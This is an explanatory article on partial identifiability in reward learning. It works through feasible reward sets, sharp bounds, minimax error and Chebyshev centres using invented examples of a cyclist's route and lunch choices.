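# Partial identifiability of reward functions and the error intervals it leaves

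## Reward functions, feedback and the rewards that fit it

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what a person wants from evidence such as their behaviour or stated preferences. The result is a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation and action, with higher numbers meaning better. Engineers need reward functions for reinforcement learning, which trains a robot or program by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function for chess is easy to write: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. Writing one for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg is harder, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives this difficulty as the reason for learning the reward from people instead. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning when the evidence is demonstrations, and preference-based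 reinforcement learning or reinforcement learning from human feedback when the evidence is choices between two courses of behaviour.

Usually many reward functions fit the evidence equally well. The true one is then only partially identifiable, which means a researcher can narrow it down to a set but no further. Sometimes every reward function in the set leads to the same decision, so the ambiguity does no harm. When they lead to different decisions, a decision based on one may be wrong under another, and the extremes of the set determine how wrong it can be.

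### States, policies and returns

Route choice is a real application of the method and a convenient example. In 2024 Barnes and colleagues fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. Rawat and Rust report improvements in route quality of 16 to 24% and know of no larger published application. The definitions here use a simpler case, an invented cyclist named Mira who leaves home each morning and heads for either the park or the main road. On one morning in five the park gate is shut, so if she has headed for the park, she has to take the road instead.

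A *state* is the situation a decision-maker is in (home, park, road, office), and an *action* is something she can do there. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in each state, possibly at random. Always heading for the park is a policy, and so is tossing a coin at home to choose between the park and the road. A *trajectory* is a course of events from start to finish, such as home, park, office. Suppose Mira's reward is 0.9 for riding through the park, 0.5 for riding along the road, and 0 for everything else. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, so the trajectory through the park has a return of 0.9 and the one along the road 0.5. In problems without a fixed end, researchers usually discount rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less.

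A policy does not fix the trajectory, because the gate may be open or shut. What it does fix, together with the environment, is how probable each event is. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work with the *visit distribution* of a policy π, written d^π. This is the list of probabilities, one for each state, action and time step, that someone following π will be in that state and take that action at that step. If Mira always heads for the park, she rides through it with probability 0.8 and along the road with probability 0.2. If she always heads for the road, the two probabilities are 0 and 1. To get the expected return J, multiply each probability by the matching reward and add up:

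J(park policy) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

J(road policy) = 0 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.50

The general formula is the same sum over all states s, actions a and steps h:

J^π(r) = Σ d^π(s, a, h) · r(s, a, h) = ⟨d^π, r⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The expected return can be written this way because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The visit distribution d^π does not depend on the reward r, so for a given policy the expected return is *linear* in the reward. Doubling every reward doubles the expected return, and the average of two reward functions gives the average of their expected returns. A single trajectory also has a visit distribution, with a 1 for everything that happens in it and a 0 for everything else, so its return is linear in the reward for the same reason.

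Because return is linear in the reward, the park policy beats the road policy by ⟨d^park − d^road, r⟩ = 0.8p − 0.8q, where p is the value of the park ride and q is the value of the road ride. For Mira, this difference is 0.32. It is also the *regret* of the road policy, the return she would lose by following it instead of the best policy.

### Feedback and the feasible set

Suppose that a friend wants to advise Mira but does not know p and q. Mira's actual reward function is the *target reward*. Lazzati and Metelli count as *feedback* any observation that can be stated as a constraint on the target reward. For example, someone who watches an expert and assumes that the expert acts optimally may conclude that no policy has a higher expected return under the target reward than the expert's. Hearing that a person likes one trajectory at least as much as another gives an inequality between the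 two returns. A remark that one action is worth 80% of a whole trajectory would also qualify.

The *feasible set* consists of all reward functions that satisfy every constraint, so it is the intersection of the sets allowed by each piece of feedback. If the friend assumes that p and q lie between 0 and 1 and that nothing else matters to Mira, each candidate reward is a point in a square. Mira says that she likes the park ride at least as much as the road, so p ≥ q, which removes half the square. She adds that the road is at least half as good as the park, so q ≥ p/2. The remaining points form a triangle with corners at (p, q) = (0, 0), (1, ½) and (1, 1), a quarter of the original square. Further feedback can shrink the triangle or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it. If no reward satisfied all the constraints, at least one constraint would have to be false.

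A reward is *partially identifiable* when the feasible set holds more than one reward, as it does here. A particular quantity may still be *point-identified*, meaning it has the same value under every reward in the set. For example, p ≥ q everywhere in the triangle, so heading for the park is always a best choice and the regret of the park policy is always zero. The regret of the road policy, 0.8(p − q), varies from one corner of the triangle to another. So whether the friend knows enough depends on what she wants the reward for. Lazzati and Metelli call this purpose the *application* and give it a loss, which measures how badly the result turns out under a given reward. The friend can recommend a route without error when the loss is regret, but she cannot say exactly how much Mira would mind losing the park.

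More mornings of watching will improve the friend's guess at how often the gate is shut, but they cannot pin down p and q. Her guess about the gate may be far off after five mornings and will be close after a thousand. But however many mornings she watches Mira set off, she cannot tell whether the target reward is (0.9, 0.5) or (0.7, 0.6), because Mira heads for the park under both. Statisticians call the first problem *estimation*, because its error shrinks as the sample grows, and the second *identification*, because a larger sample does not solve it. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, traces the formal distinction to the economist Tjalling Koopmans. In 1949 Koopmans proposed supposing that the researcher already knows the full probability distribution of the observations, as if from an infinite sample, and asking what remains undetermined.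 Settling what remains requires "better data", in Manski's phrase, rather than more of the same. The friend might ask Mira how long a detour she would accept for the sake of the park.

Lazzati and Metelli likewise first define the feasible set as if all policies and transition probabilities were known exactly, and then ask how many samples are needed to approximate it.

### Potential shaping

Some reward functions are hard to tell apart for a purely arithmetical reason. To see it, let the reward depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, do. Choose any function Φ that gives a number to each state, with zero for states where the process ends. *Potential shaping* replaces the reward R by

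R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. Every step thus gains the discounted potential of the state it leads to and loses the potential of the state it leaves. Over a trajectory that runs through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the added terms telescope:

Σₜ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), with t running from 0 to n − 1

The potentials of intermediate states cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once, one step later, with a minus sign. If the process ends at sₙ, then Φ(sₙ) is zero. If it never ends, γⁿΦ(sₙ) tends to zero as n grows. In both cases, the return of every complete trajectory from s₀ changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the differences in expected return between policies stay the same, and so do the optimal policies.

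If γ = 1 and the park has a potential of 0.4 while every other state has zero, Mira now earns 0.4 for arriving in the park, and the reward for riding through it drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the same as for the road. A morning through the park still returns 0.9 in total. Under the first reward she enjoys the ride, while under the second she enjoys getting to the park and finds the ride itself no better than the road. Both rewards assign the same return to every complete morning. The friend's triangle left out the second reward because she had assumed that only the two rides matter to Mira, not because any feedback ruled it out.

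Ng, Harada and Russell introduced the transformation in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward except multiplying it by a positive constant may lead to suboptimal policies in some environment.

### From degeneracy to a measured error

Stuart Russell set out the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998 and observed that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. Two years later, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal. They treated the set's size as a defect, which they called degeneracy, and removed it with a heuristic that picks the reward that most favours the observed policy over the alternatives. In 2023, Skalse and colleagues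 studied the set itself. They worked out what demonstrations, comparisons and other sources leave undetermined even with infinite data, and which applications can tolerate that ambiguity. Their test has a yes-or-no answer, so a source that narrowly fails counts the same as one that fails badly. Lazzati and Metelli replaced the test with a number, the smallest worst-case loss that any answer can guarantee. They posted a first version in January 2025 as *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, and the paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 as *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems*.

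### Sharp bounds, from a survey to a reward

Skalse and colleagues say they follow the econometrician Charles Manski in describing the ambiguity instead of assuming it away. Manski finds scattered cases of this approach in econometrics from the 1930s onwards and a coherent body of work from the 1990s. He calls a quantity partially identified when the data and assumptions rule out some of its logically possible values but leave more than one.

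A survey with missing answers is the standard illustration. Suppose that 80% of a population would answer a yes-or-no question if asked, and that 60% of those who answer say yes. The share of yes in the whole population is then

0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × x = 0.48 + 0.20x

where x is the unknown share of yes among the people who do not answer. If nothing else is certain about them, x can be anything from 0 to 1, and the population share lies between 48% and 68%. Both ends are possible: all the silent people might say no, or all of them yes. The width of the interval equals the share of people who do not answer.

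A larger sample does not narrow the interval. In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) computed the worst-case error (the square root of the maximum mean square error) of a pollster who reports the interval's midpoint, here 58%. With N respondents, this error is ½√(0.8²/N + 0.2²). It is 10.8 percentage points with 100 respondents and 10.0 with 10,000, and it never falls below 10.

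A bound is *valid* if it contains the value of the quantity in every case that the data and assumptions allow. A valid bound is *sharp* if no narrower interval is valid. In the survey, "between 40% and 75%" is valid but not sharp, while "between 48% and 68%" is both. "Between 50% and 65%" is not valid, since the true share might be 49%. The usual way to prove that a bound is sharp is to give, for each end, a case that fits everything known and reaches that end. A sharp bound does not show which values inside it are more probable. It also differs from a confidence interval. *Bounding MrP* (2026), a paper on estimating regional opinion, explains that bounds express uncertainty from limited data availability, while confidence intervals express sampling uncertainty.

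Such bounds are usually criticized as too wide to use. The statistician William Cochran helped propose worst-case calculations for surveys in 1954 and later played them down for this reason. For example, Dominitz and Manski discuss a *New York Times*/Siena College poll of July 2024 with a stated margin of 2.8 points and a response rate of about 1.4%. With no assumption about nonrespondents, the survey formula gives an interval from under 1% to over 99%. However, *Bounding MrP* reports narrow bounds for opinion in Swiss referendums and on same-sex marriage in the United States.

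Stronger assumptions can tighten a bound, but they make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. In the example where 80% of people answer, a pollster who assumes that the other 20% resemble them gets exactly 60%. One who makes the weaker assumption that between 40% and 80% of the nonrespondents would say yes gets an interval from 56% to 64%.

The same reasoning gives a sharp bound on the error of Mira's friend. If she recommends the road, her error is the regret of the road policy, 0.8(p − q). Over the triangle, this ranges from 0 at the corner (1, 1) to 0.4 at (1, ½). Mira's own regret of 0.32 lies within this range. If Mira had not said that the road is at least half as good as the park, (1, 0) would also be a feasible reward, and the sharp bound would run from 0 to 0.8.

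## Three options ranked by a person: from the feasible set to the tightest error interval

Choosing lunch is simpler than choosing a route because no gate can be shut, and every step from the feedback to the error can be worked out by hand. Suppose that Mira can eat at a bakery, a café or a canteen. Let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be her rewards from these places, in that order, each between 0 and 1. The triple (1, 0, 0) means that she gets the maximum reward from the bakery and none from the other two. Her friend wants to know r₁ − r₃, the bakery's lead over the canteen, to judge how much farther it is worth walking to the bakery. The example and its numbers are invented.

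### Narrowing the answer

Before Mira says anything, r₁ − r₃ can be anything from −1, as under (0, 0, 1), to 1, as under (1, 0, 0).

Mira then says she likes the bakery at least as much as the café. The constraint r₁ ≥ r₂ removes half of the possible rewards. But (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0) both satisfy it, so the range for r₁ − r₃ is still −1 to 1.

Next, she says she likes the café at least as much as the canteen. Now r₁ ≥ r₂ ≥ r₃, so the bakery's lead over the canteen cannot be negative. It is 0 if she likes all three places equally and 1 under (1, 0, 0), so the range is 0 to 1.

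Finally, the friend learns how Mira chooses when the canteen is closed. In the long run she goes to the bakery on 60% of those days and to the café on 40%. A common assumption about such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of preferring one option grow exponentially with its lead:

P(bakery) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂), so the odds are e^(r₁ − r₂)

The odds here are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so r₁ − r₂ = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. The bakery's lead over the canteen is therefore 0.405 + (r₂ − r₃). It is smallest when the café and the canteen are equally good, for example under (0.405, 0, 0), and largest under (1, 0.595, 0). The lead now ranges from 0.405 to 1.

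The friend learns more from wavering choices than from a firm ranking. Skalse and colleagues explain that a noiseless comparison gives only the order of two options, while in this model, how often someone picks the less preferred option depends on the size of the gap. If Mira always chose the better place, she would go to the bakery every day whether its lead was 0.1 or 0.9.

If the friend also knew that Mira chose the café over the canteen 55% of the time, then r₂ − r₃ would be ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.201, and the bakery's lead would have a single value, about 0.606. The lead would then be point-identified, but the reward would still be only partially identifiable, because adding the same small amount to r₁, r₂ and r₃ changes none of the differences, so infinitely many rewards would fit. In what follows, the friend has only the ranking and the 60% figure.

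The number of rewards left in the feasible set is thus a poor guide to how much the friend knows about her question. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with a similar redundancy in robust reinforcement learning, which trains a policy against the worst reward in a given set. Such a set can hold many rewards that differ only by potential shaping and so lead to the same behaviour. In the paper's example, the set is a square, and keeping one reward from each group of equivalent ones reduces it to a one-dimensional set without changing the best worst-case return. The search for the worst reward also gets easier because it no longer includes equivalent rewards.

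### Where the upper end comes from

The last two ranges end at 1 only because of the assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Without it, r₃ could be −10 or −1,000 and still fit both the ranking and the 60% figure. The range would run from 0.405 to infinity, and every answer would have an infinite worst-case error.

The same can happen when the answer is a policy. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) constructs a problem in which an expert's behaviour in one environment has to guide a choice in another. Some rewards, which can be of any size, make all policies equally good in the expert's environment, so the demonstrations cannot exclude them. In the new environment, these rewards favour one action or the other. For any chosen policy, feasible rewards can therefore make the gap between it and the best policy arbitrarily large.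 To avoid this, the paper restricts the rewards to a bounded set.

The strength of the assumption behind the limits depends on the feedback. With the ranking alone, the limits only set the unit, so a scale from 0 to 10 would make every number ten times as large. The Bradley–Terry model already has a unit, because it turns a lead of 0.405 into a share of 60%, so adding limits is a claim about how much Mira can care about lunch. If rewards could go up to 2, the bakery's lead could be anything from 0.405 to 2. With a limit of 1, no lead can exceed 1, so Mira can choose the bakery over the café at most e/(1 + e) ≈ 73% of the time. If she chose it 80% of the time, no reward would fit, and the friend would have to drop the limits or change the model. One possible change is to multiply the returns by a factor β, as Skalse and colleagues do. With β = 2, choices are less noisy, and a share of 60%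 corresponds to a lead of only 0.203.

### The best answer and its worst-case error

Suppose the friend has to give one number as her estimate of h(r), which here is r₁ − r₃. Let m and M be the smallest and largest values of h over the feasible set. The interval from m to M is sharp because each endpoint is the value of h at some feasible reward, and either reward could be the target reward.

If she answers x, the truth that would embarrass her most lies at one end of the interval. Her worst-case error is therefore the larger of x − m and M − x. These two distances always add up to M − m or, if x lies outside the interval, one of them is larger than M − m by itself. So the larger one is at least (M − m)/2, and it is exactly that when the two are equal, at the midpoint:

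best answer: x = (m + M)/2

minimax error: minₓ maxᵣ |x − h(r)| = (M − m)/2

The *minimax error* is the smallest worst-case error that any answer can guarantee. Lazzati and Metelli prove this result for any function h, linear or not, that has a smallest and a largest value on the set. If Mira had said she strictly prefers the bakery to the café and the café to the canteen, a lead of 0 would be impossible, but the lead could still be arbitrarily close to 0. The midpoint and the guaranteed error would stay the same.

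With the ranking, the best answer and the minimax error are both 0.5. With the 60% figure, the best answer is 0.703 and the minimax error is 0.297. For larger problems, Lazzati and Metelli's Rob-ReL algorithm finds m and M numerically.

According to Lazzati and Metelli, most reward-learning methods instead take an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and treat it as the target reward. Suppose a method returns (1, 0.595, 0), which fits everything Mira has said and done and puts the bakery's lead at 1. If her actual reward is (0.405, 0, 0), the lead is 0.405 and the error is 0.595, twice the minimax error. In general, an arbitrary feasible reward can err by as much as M − m. The method may happen to return a reward that puts the lead near the middle of the interval, but the feedback doesn't guarantee this.

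Lazzati and Metelli minimise the worst-case error because the feedback gives them a set of rewards but no probabilities. Someone who has probabilities can minimise the average error instead, which is how they describe the Bayesian approach that Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007. If the friend thinks that all rewards compatible with the ranking and the 60% figure are equally probable, the bakery's lead is as likely to be below 0.58 as above it, and 0.58 is the answer with the smallest average error. Its worst-case error is 0.42, compared with 0.297 for the midpoint. She would do better on average if her probabilities are right, but nothing Mira has said supports them.

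The interval may also contain values that no feasible reward gives. This cannot happen with the ranking or the 60% figure. Both are linear constraints, so the average of two feasible rewards is also feasible (the set is *convex*), and the bakery's lead can take every value between m and M. *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* gives an example where it does happen. A driver who is late goes at 100 km/h where the limit is 50. Only two rewards are feasible. Under one, the driver always likes to go fast, and so will also go at 100 km/h when not late. Under the other, the driver breaks the limit only when late, and will otherwise go at 50. The minimax answer is 75, which is certain to be wrong by 25 km/h. That is sensible if larger errors are worse, but if only an exactly correct prediction is useful, 50 or 100 is a better guess.

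### The error interval of a given answer

Often the answer is already there, perhaps because someone guessed it before hearing the feedback or took it from an older model, and the question is how wrong it may be. The tightest interval that is sure to contain the error of x runs

from minᵣ |x − h(r)| to maxᵣ |x − h(r)|

with r ranging over the feasible set. *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* states this for the error of using one reward in place of another. The reasoning is the same as for m and M: the target reward could be the feasible reward that suits the answer best or the one that suits it worst, so neither end can move inwards.

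The ranking alone puts the bakery's lead between 0 and 1. A guess of 0.9 may be exactly right or off by as much as 0.9, so its error interval is 0 to 0.9. The midpoint, 0.5, has an error interval of 0 to 0.5. If the friend had assumed that Mira slightly preferred the canteen, with a lead of −0.3 for the bakery, the friend's error would be between 0.3 and 1.3, because the nearest possible true lead is 0 and the farthest is 1.

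The lower end of the error interval is above zero only if x contradicts the feedback, meaning that no feasible reward gives x. Otherwise it is zero, and only the upper end is informative. Further feedback can rule out an answer that was previously feasible. A guess of 0.3 is compatible with the ranking, but once the friend hears about the 60%, she knows that the guess is too low by at least 0.105 and at most 0.7. In the late driver example, the error interval for 75 km/h is a single point, 25, although the speed remains unknown.

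Other losses work the same way. If the friend tosses a coin to send Mira to the bakery or the canteen, Mira's regret is half of r₁ − r₃. Given the 60% figure, this is between 0.203 and 0.5.

### Answers, losses and the minimax choice

Lazzati and Metelli pair an application's loss with a set X of possible answers, and write L(r, x) for the loss from answering x if r is the target reward. For the bakery's lead, X contains all numbers and the loss is |x − (r₁ − r₃)|. In planning, X contains all policies and the loss is regret. In imitation, X also contains policies, but the loss is the absolute difference between the chosen policy's expected return and that of the policy to be imitated. If a policy must keep some expected cost below a limit, X contains only the policies that do, and regret is relative to the best of those.

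If the target reward were known, one would simply choose the x with the smallest loss under it. What Lazzati and Metelli propose instead is the *minimax choice*, the x that minimises the largest loss over the feasible set R:

x* ∈ arg minₓ max over r in R of L(r, x)

I = minₓ max over r in R of L(r, x)

The number I is the minimax error again, now for any loss. They call it the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for the application. Feedback that removes rewards from R cannot raise the maximum, so it can only lower I or leave it unchanged. If the value of I is unacceptably large, the minimax choice is still the safest answer, but one has to collect more feedback or settle for a weaker guarantee. They point out that this pattern already fits some older imitation algorithms, which choose the policy that falls least short of the expert's return under the worst reward in some class.

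If the friend books lunch for Mira instead of making an estimate, the loss is Mira's regret. The friend may choose at random. Before any feedback, the safest policy is to pick each place with probability one third. If Mira likes only one of them, the friend misses it two times out of three, so the expected regret is 0.667. Once the friend knows that r₁ ≥ r₂, she can rule out the café, because the bakery is never worse. Tossing a coin between the bakery and the canteen then limits the expected regret to 0.5. Given the full ranking, the friend books the bakery, and the regret is zero because the bakery is a best choice under every feasible reward.

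| What the friend knows | Range of r₁ − r₃ | Best estimate | Minimax error of the estimate | Minimax regret of the booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.667 |
| Bakery ≥ café | −1 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bakery ≥ café ≥ canteen | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The ranking and the 60% figure | 0.405 to 1 | 0.703 | 0.297 | 0 |

Hearing that the bakery is at least as good as the café helps the friend book but doesn't improve her estimate. The reverse is true of the 60% figure. The ranking is enough to decide where Mira should eat, but not whether the bakery is worth walking ten more minutes.

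The friend can use the same numbers to choose her next question. Lazzati and Metelli define the *information gain* of a piece of feedback as how much it lowers I. Since nobody knows the reply in advance, they suggest asking the question whose least helpful reply still gives the largest gain. Suppose the friend knows only that r₁ ≥ r₂ and wants to estimate r₁ − r₃. If she asks Mira to compare the café with the canteen and Mira prefers the café, I falls from 1 to 0.5. But if Mira prefers the canteen, the range is still −1 to 1, because (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both fit. If the friend instead asks Mira to compare the bakery with the canteen, the range shrinks to either 0 to 1 or −1 to 0, so the gain is 0.5 whatever Mira replies.

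The coin toss between the bakery and the canteen also shows why people complain about worst-case choices, because it protects Mira in case she cares only for the canteen, even if her friend finds that improbable. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) discusses this problem as over-conservatism. If the set of rewards is too broad, the policy may become too cautious, and the worst-case reward itself may be implausible. The paper's remedy is to admit only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, which for lunch might be price and noise. If the canteen were both more expensive and louder than the bakery, and Mira certainly disliked expense and noise, (0, 0, 1) would be ruled out and the friend could book the bakery. As with Manski's survey bounds, the friend would get a tighter result by assuming more.

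### A yes-or-no criterion and a near miss

In the framework of Skalse and colleagues, both the data and the application are functions of the reward. The function f gives what a learner would observe with unlimited data if R were the target reward, and g gives the output that the application needs. Rewards with the same value of f form a group that the data cannot separate, and the division of all rewards into such groups is the *invariance partition* of f. The data are sufficient for the application if

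f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of rewards. For example, let f be Mira's order of preference among the three places. If g names her favourite place, with ties going to the place that comes first in the list, the answer is yes. If g is r₁ − r₃, the answer is no: (1, 0.5, 0) and (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) give the same order, but the bakery's lead is 1 under one and 0.2 under the other.

This criterion has the advantage of covering every possible target reward at once, before anyone has collected data. Its conclusions also carry over from one quantity to others computed from it. If one can compute g from the value of f, then f is sufficient for g. If an intermediate quantity is too ambiguous for an application, so is everything computed from it.

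The criterion has the drawback that it treats narrow failures the same as bad ones. Lazzati and Metelli give an example with one state, three actions and a single step. Two rewards are feasible, (1, 0, 0) and (1 − Δ, 1, 0), where Δ is a small positive number. Action 1 is best under the first reward and action 2 is best under the second, so the feedback fails the criterion no matter how small Δ is. But someone who takes action 1 loses nothing under the first reward and only Δ under the second.

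Mixing the actions does slightly better still. Action 3 never helps, so let p be the probability of taking action 2. The expected regret is p under (1, 0, 0), because action 2 is worth nothing there, and (1 − p)Δ under (1 − Δ, 1, 0). Raising p increases one and lowers the other, so the worst case is smallest when they are equal:

p = (1 − p)Δ, which gives p = Δ/(1 + Δ)

The minimax regret is therefore Δ/(1 + Δ). For Δ = 0.1, achieving this means taking action 2 one time in eleven, with an expected regret of 0.091 instead of 0.1.

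Lazzati and Metelli make a slip when they remark in passing that the robust choice here is to play actions 1 and 2 with equal probabilities. An equal mixture has an expected regret of 0.5 under (1, 0, 0), which is five times the worst-case regret of taking action 1 when Δ = 0.1. It is the minimax choice only for Δ = 1, when the two rewards mirror each other. They also give the uninformativeness as Δ, which is correct if only a single action can be chosen but slightly too high if mixing is allowed. Neither point affects their argument that a number is more useful here than a yes or no.

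They add that setting the tolerated loss to zero gives the criterion of Skalse and colleagues, which is almost true. Minimax regret is zero whenever one choice is best under every feasible reward, even if other choices tie with it under some of them. Mira's ranking permits (0.5, 0.5, 0), under which the café is as good as the bakery, so her complete list of best places varies across the feasible rewards, but she can still book the bakery without risk.

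### When the answer is itself a reward

Sometimes the learner has to deliver a whole reward function, because the reward is the object of interest or the eventual question is not yet known. A learner that will later have to judge an unspecified trajectory cannot prepare an answer for each one, because the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. It is easier to store one reward and use it when the trajectory is known. The loss is then some kind of distance between the stored reward and the target reward. It could be the Euclidean distance, the largest error in any entry, the largest error in the return of any trajectory, or the regret of a policy that is optimal under the stored reward.

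The minimax choice in this case is the *Chebyshev centre* of the feasible set, the point that minimises the distance to the farthest feasible reward. This minimum distance is the *Chebyshev radius*, and it equals the uninformativeness. With straight-line distance, these are the centre and radius of the smallest ball that contains the set. The *diameter* is the largest distance between two feasible rewards, which is the worst-case error from choosing an arbitrary feasible reward.

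With the ranking and the 60% figure again as feedback, r₁ runs from 0.405 to 1 over the feasible set, while r₂ and r₃ each run from 0 to 0.595. If the loss is the largest error in any entry, the centre must be at the midpoint of each range, (0.703, 0.297, 0.297), and the radius is 0.297. This reward puts the bakery's lead over the canteen, r₁ − r₃, at 0.405, the lowest feasible value, so its worst-case error for the lead is 0.595. The best reward to store under this loss is therefore as bad as any feasible reward for estimating the lead. *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* concludes more generally that two applications may need different rewards, even when the feedback is the same.

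That centre lies inside the feasible set, but a centre can also fall outside it. Suppose Mira has said only that the three places are worth at least 2 in total. Each reward can still be anything from 0 to 1, so the centre is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with a radius of 0.5. These rewards add up to 1.5, which contradicts what she said. Any reward that satisfies the constraint has an entry of at least 2/3, and the true value of that entry might be 0, so its worst-case error is at least 0.667. The error interval is 0.167 to 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and 0 to 0.667 for (2/3, 2/3, 2/3). Choosing the centre therefore reduces the worst-case error but rules out being exactly right. The numbers are rescaled from an example that Lazzati and Metelli take from the literature on estimation.

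They also prove that the centre can lie outside the set when the loss is regret. There is one state, one step and three actions, and the feasible rewards are

r = (1, 0, 0.5) and r′ = (0, 1, 0.5)

Someone who stores r will take action 1 and lose 1 if the target is r′, and someone who stores r′ will take action 2 and lose the same amount if the target is r. Storing a reward such as (0, 0, 1) instead makes action 3 the only best action. Neither r nor r′ would lead anyone to take action 3, but it is worth 0.5 under both, so the regret is 0.5 in either case.

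Adding the rewards on the line between r and r′ to the feasible set does not help. These rewards have the form (t, 1 − t, 0.5), and since t and 1 − t cannot both be below 0.5, action 3 is never the only best action. At t = 0.5 all three actions tie, and someone who breaks the tie badly can still lose 1. So even when the feasible set is convex, the safest reward to store may be one that the feedback excludes. Lazzati and Metelli find this counterintuitive because they know of no earlier work on reward learning that looked for a reward outside the feasible set.

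How much can one gain by using the centre instead of an arbitrary feasible reward? If the loss is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, the gain is at most a factor of two. To see why, let a and b be the two feasible rewards that are farthest apart, at a distance D, and let c be any answer. Going from a to b by way of c cannot be shorter than going directly, so

D ≤ d(a, c) + d(c, b)

At least one of the distances on the right is D/2 or more, so the worst-case error of c is also at least D/2. The estimate of a single number, such as r₁ − r₃, has a worst-case error of exactly D/2.

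For straight-line distance, the centre is also guaranteed to reduce the worst-case error by at least 29%, however many entries the reward function has. This follows from a theorem that Heinrich Jung published in 1901, which states that, in n dimensions, the radius is at most √(n/(2(n + 1))) times the diameter. Here n is the number of entries. The factor is 0.5 for one entry, 0.577 for two and 0.612 for three, and it approaches 0.707 as n grows. It can be more than one half because, in an equilateral triangle for example, the corners are all one side length apart but the centre is 0.577 side lengths from each of them.

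Regret satisfies neither condition, so the gain can be unlimited. Mira's ranking shows this. One of the rewards that fit it is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), under which all three places tie. A friend who stores that reward might book the canteen, and if Mira's actual reward is (1, 0, 0), her regret is 1, the largest possible, so the diameter is 1. A friend who stores (1, 0, 0) will always book the bakery, which is a best choice under every feasible reward, so the radius is zero. Lazzati and Metelli prove the general version for a set that contains every reward under which a given policy is optimal. The radius is zero, while the diameter can be as large as H, the number of time steps and therefore the highest possible return.

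The triangle inequality fails because regret depends on how much the target's rewards differ. Storing (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) gives a regret of at most 0.01 if the target is (0.01, 0, 0), and storing (0.01, 0, 0) gives zero regret if the target is (1, 0, 0), since both make the bakery best. But storing (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) when the target is (1, 0, 0) can give a regret of 1, far more than the sum of 0.01 and 0. A learner that returns whichever feasible reward its optimiser reaches may therefore fail badly at a task even when the feedback was sufficient for it.

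## An expert who acts optimally and an expert who chooses with noise

Mira told her friend what she preferred, but often nobody can ask, and the only evidence is what a person does. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer assumes a rule for how an expert's reward leads to her actions, then uses it to infer the reward from the actions. How much he learns depends heavily on that rule. An expert whose choices waver reveals more about her reward than one who chooses consistently, as with Mira's lunches.

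### Rewards that make an expert optimal

Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that a constant reward fits every optimal expert. If every action in every state earns a reward of c, every policy has a return of cH over H steps, or c/(1 − γ) in a discounted problem that never ends. Every policy is therefore optimal, and no amount of observed behaviour can rule this reward out. If the process can stop early, a positive constant favours policies that prolong it, but a reward of zero everywhere still fits.

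The other rewards that fit have a simple form. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give it for problems with a fixed number of steps. A reward makes the expert optimal exactly when one can write it as

r(s, a, h) = V(s, h) − Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, h + 1) − A(s, a, h)

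where the sum runs over the next states s′, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′. The function V can be anything, as long as it is zero after the last step. The penalty A is zero for actions the expert takes, and zero or more for all others.

V(s, h) is the return that the expert can expect from state s at step h onwards. For an action she takes, the immediate reward and the expected value of the next state add up to exactly V(s, h). For an action she never takes, they add up to V(s, h) minus the penalty, so she cannot gain by switching to it. Conversely, given any reward that makes her optimal, one can compute V as her expected return and A as the loss from each action she avoids. (Lindner and colleagues print a plus sign before the next-state value, but the sums only work with a minus.)

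On Mira's ride to work, the expert heads for the park, and the gate is open with probability 0.8. Suppose again that only the two rides have rewards, p for the park and q for the road. Then V is p in the park, q on the road and 0.8p + 0.2q at home. Heading for the road brings no immediate reward, so the formula becomes

0 = (0.8p + 0.2q) − q − A, which gives A = 0.8(p − q)

The penalty is the regret of the road policy, and the condition that it is not negative is just p ≥ q.

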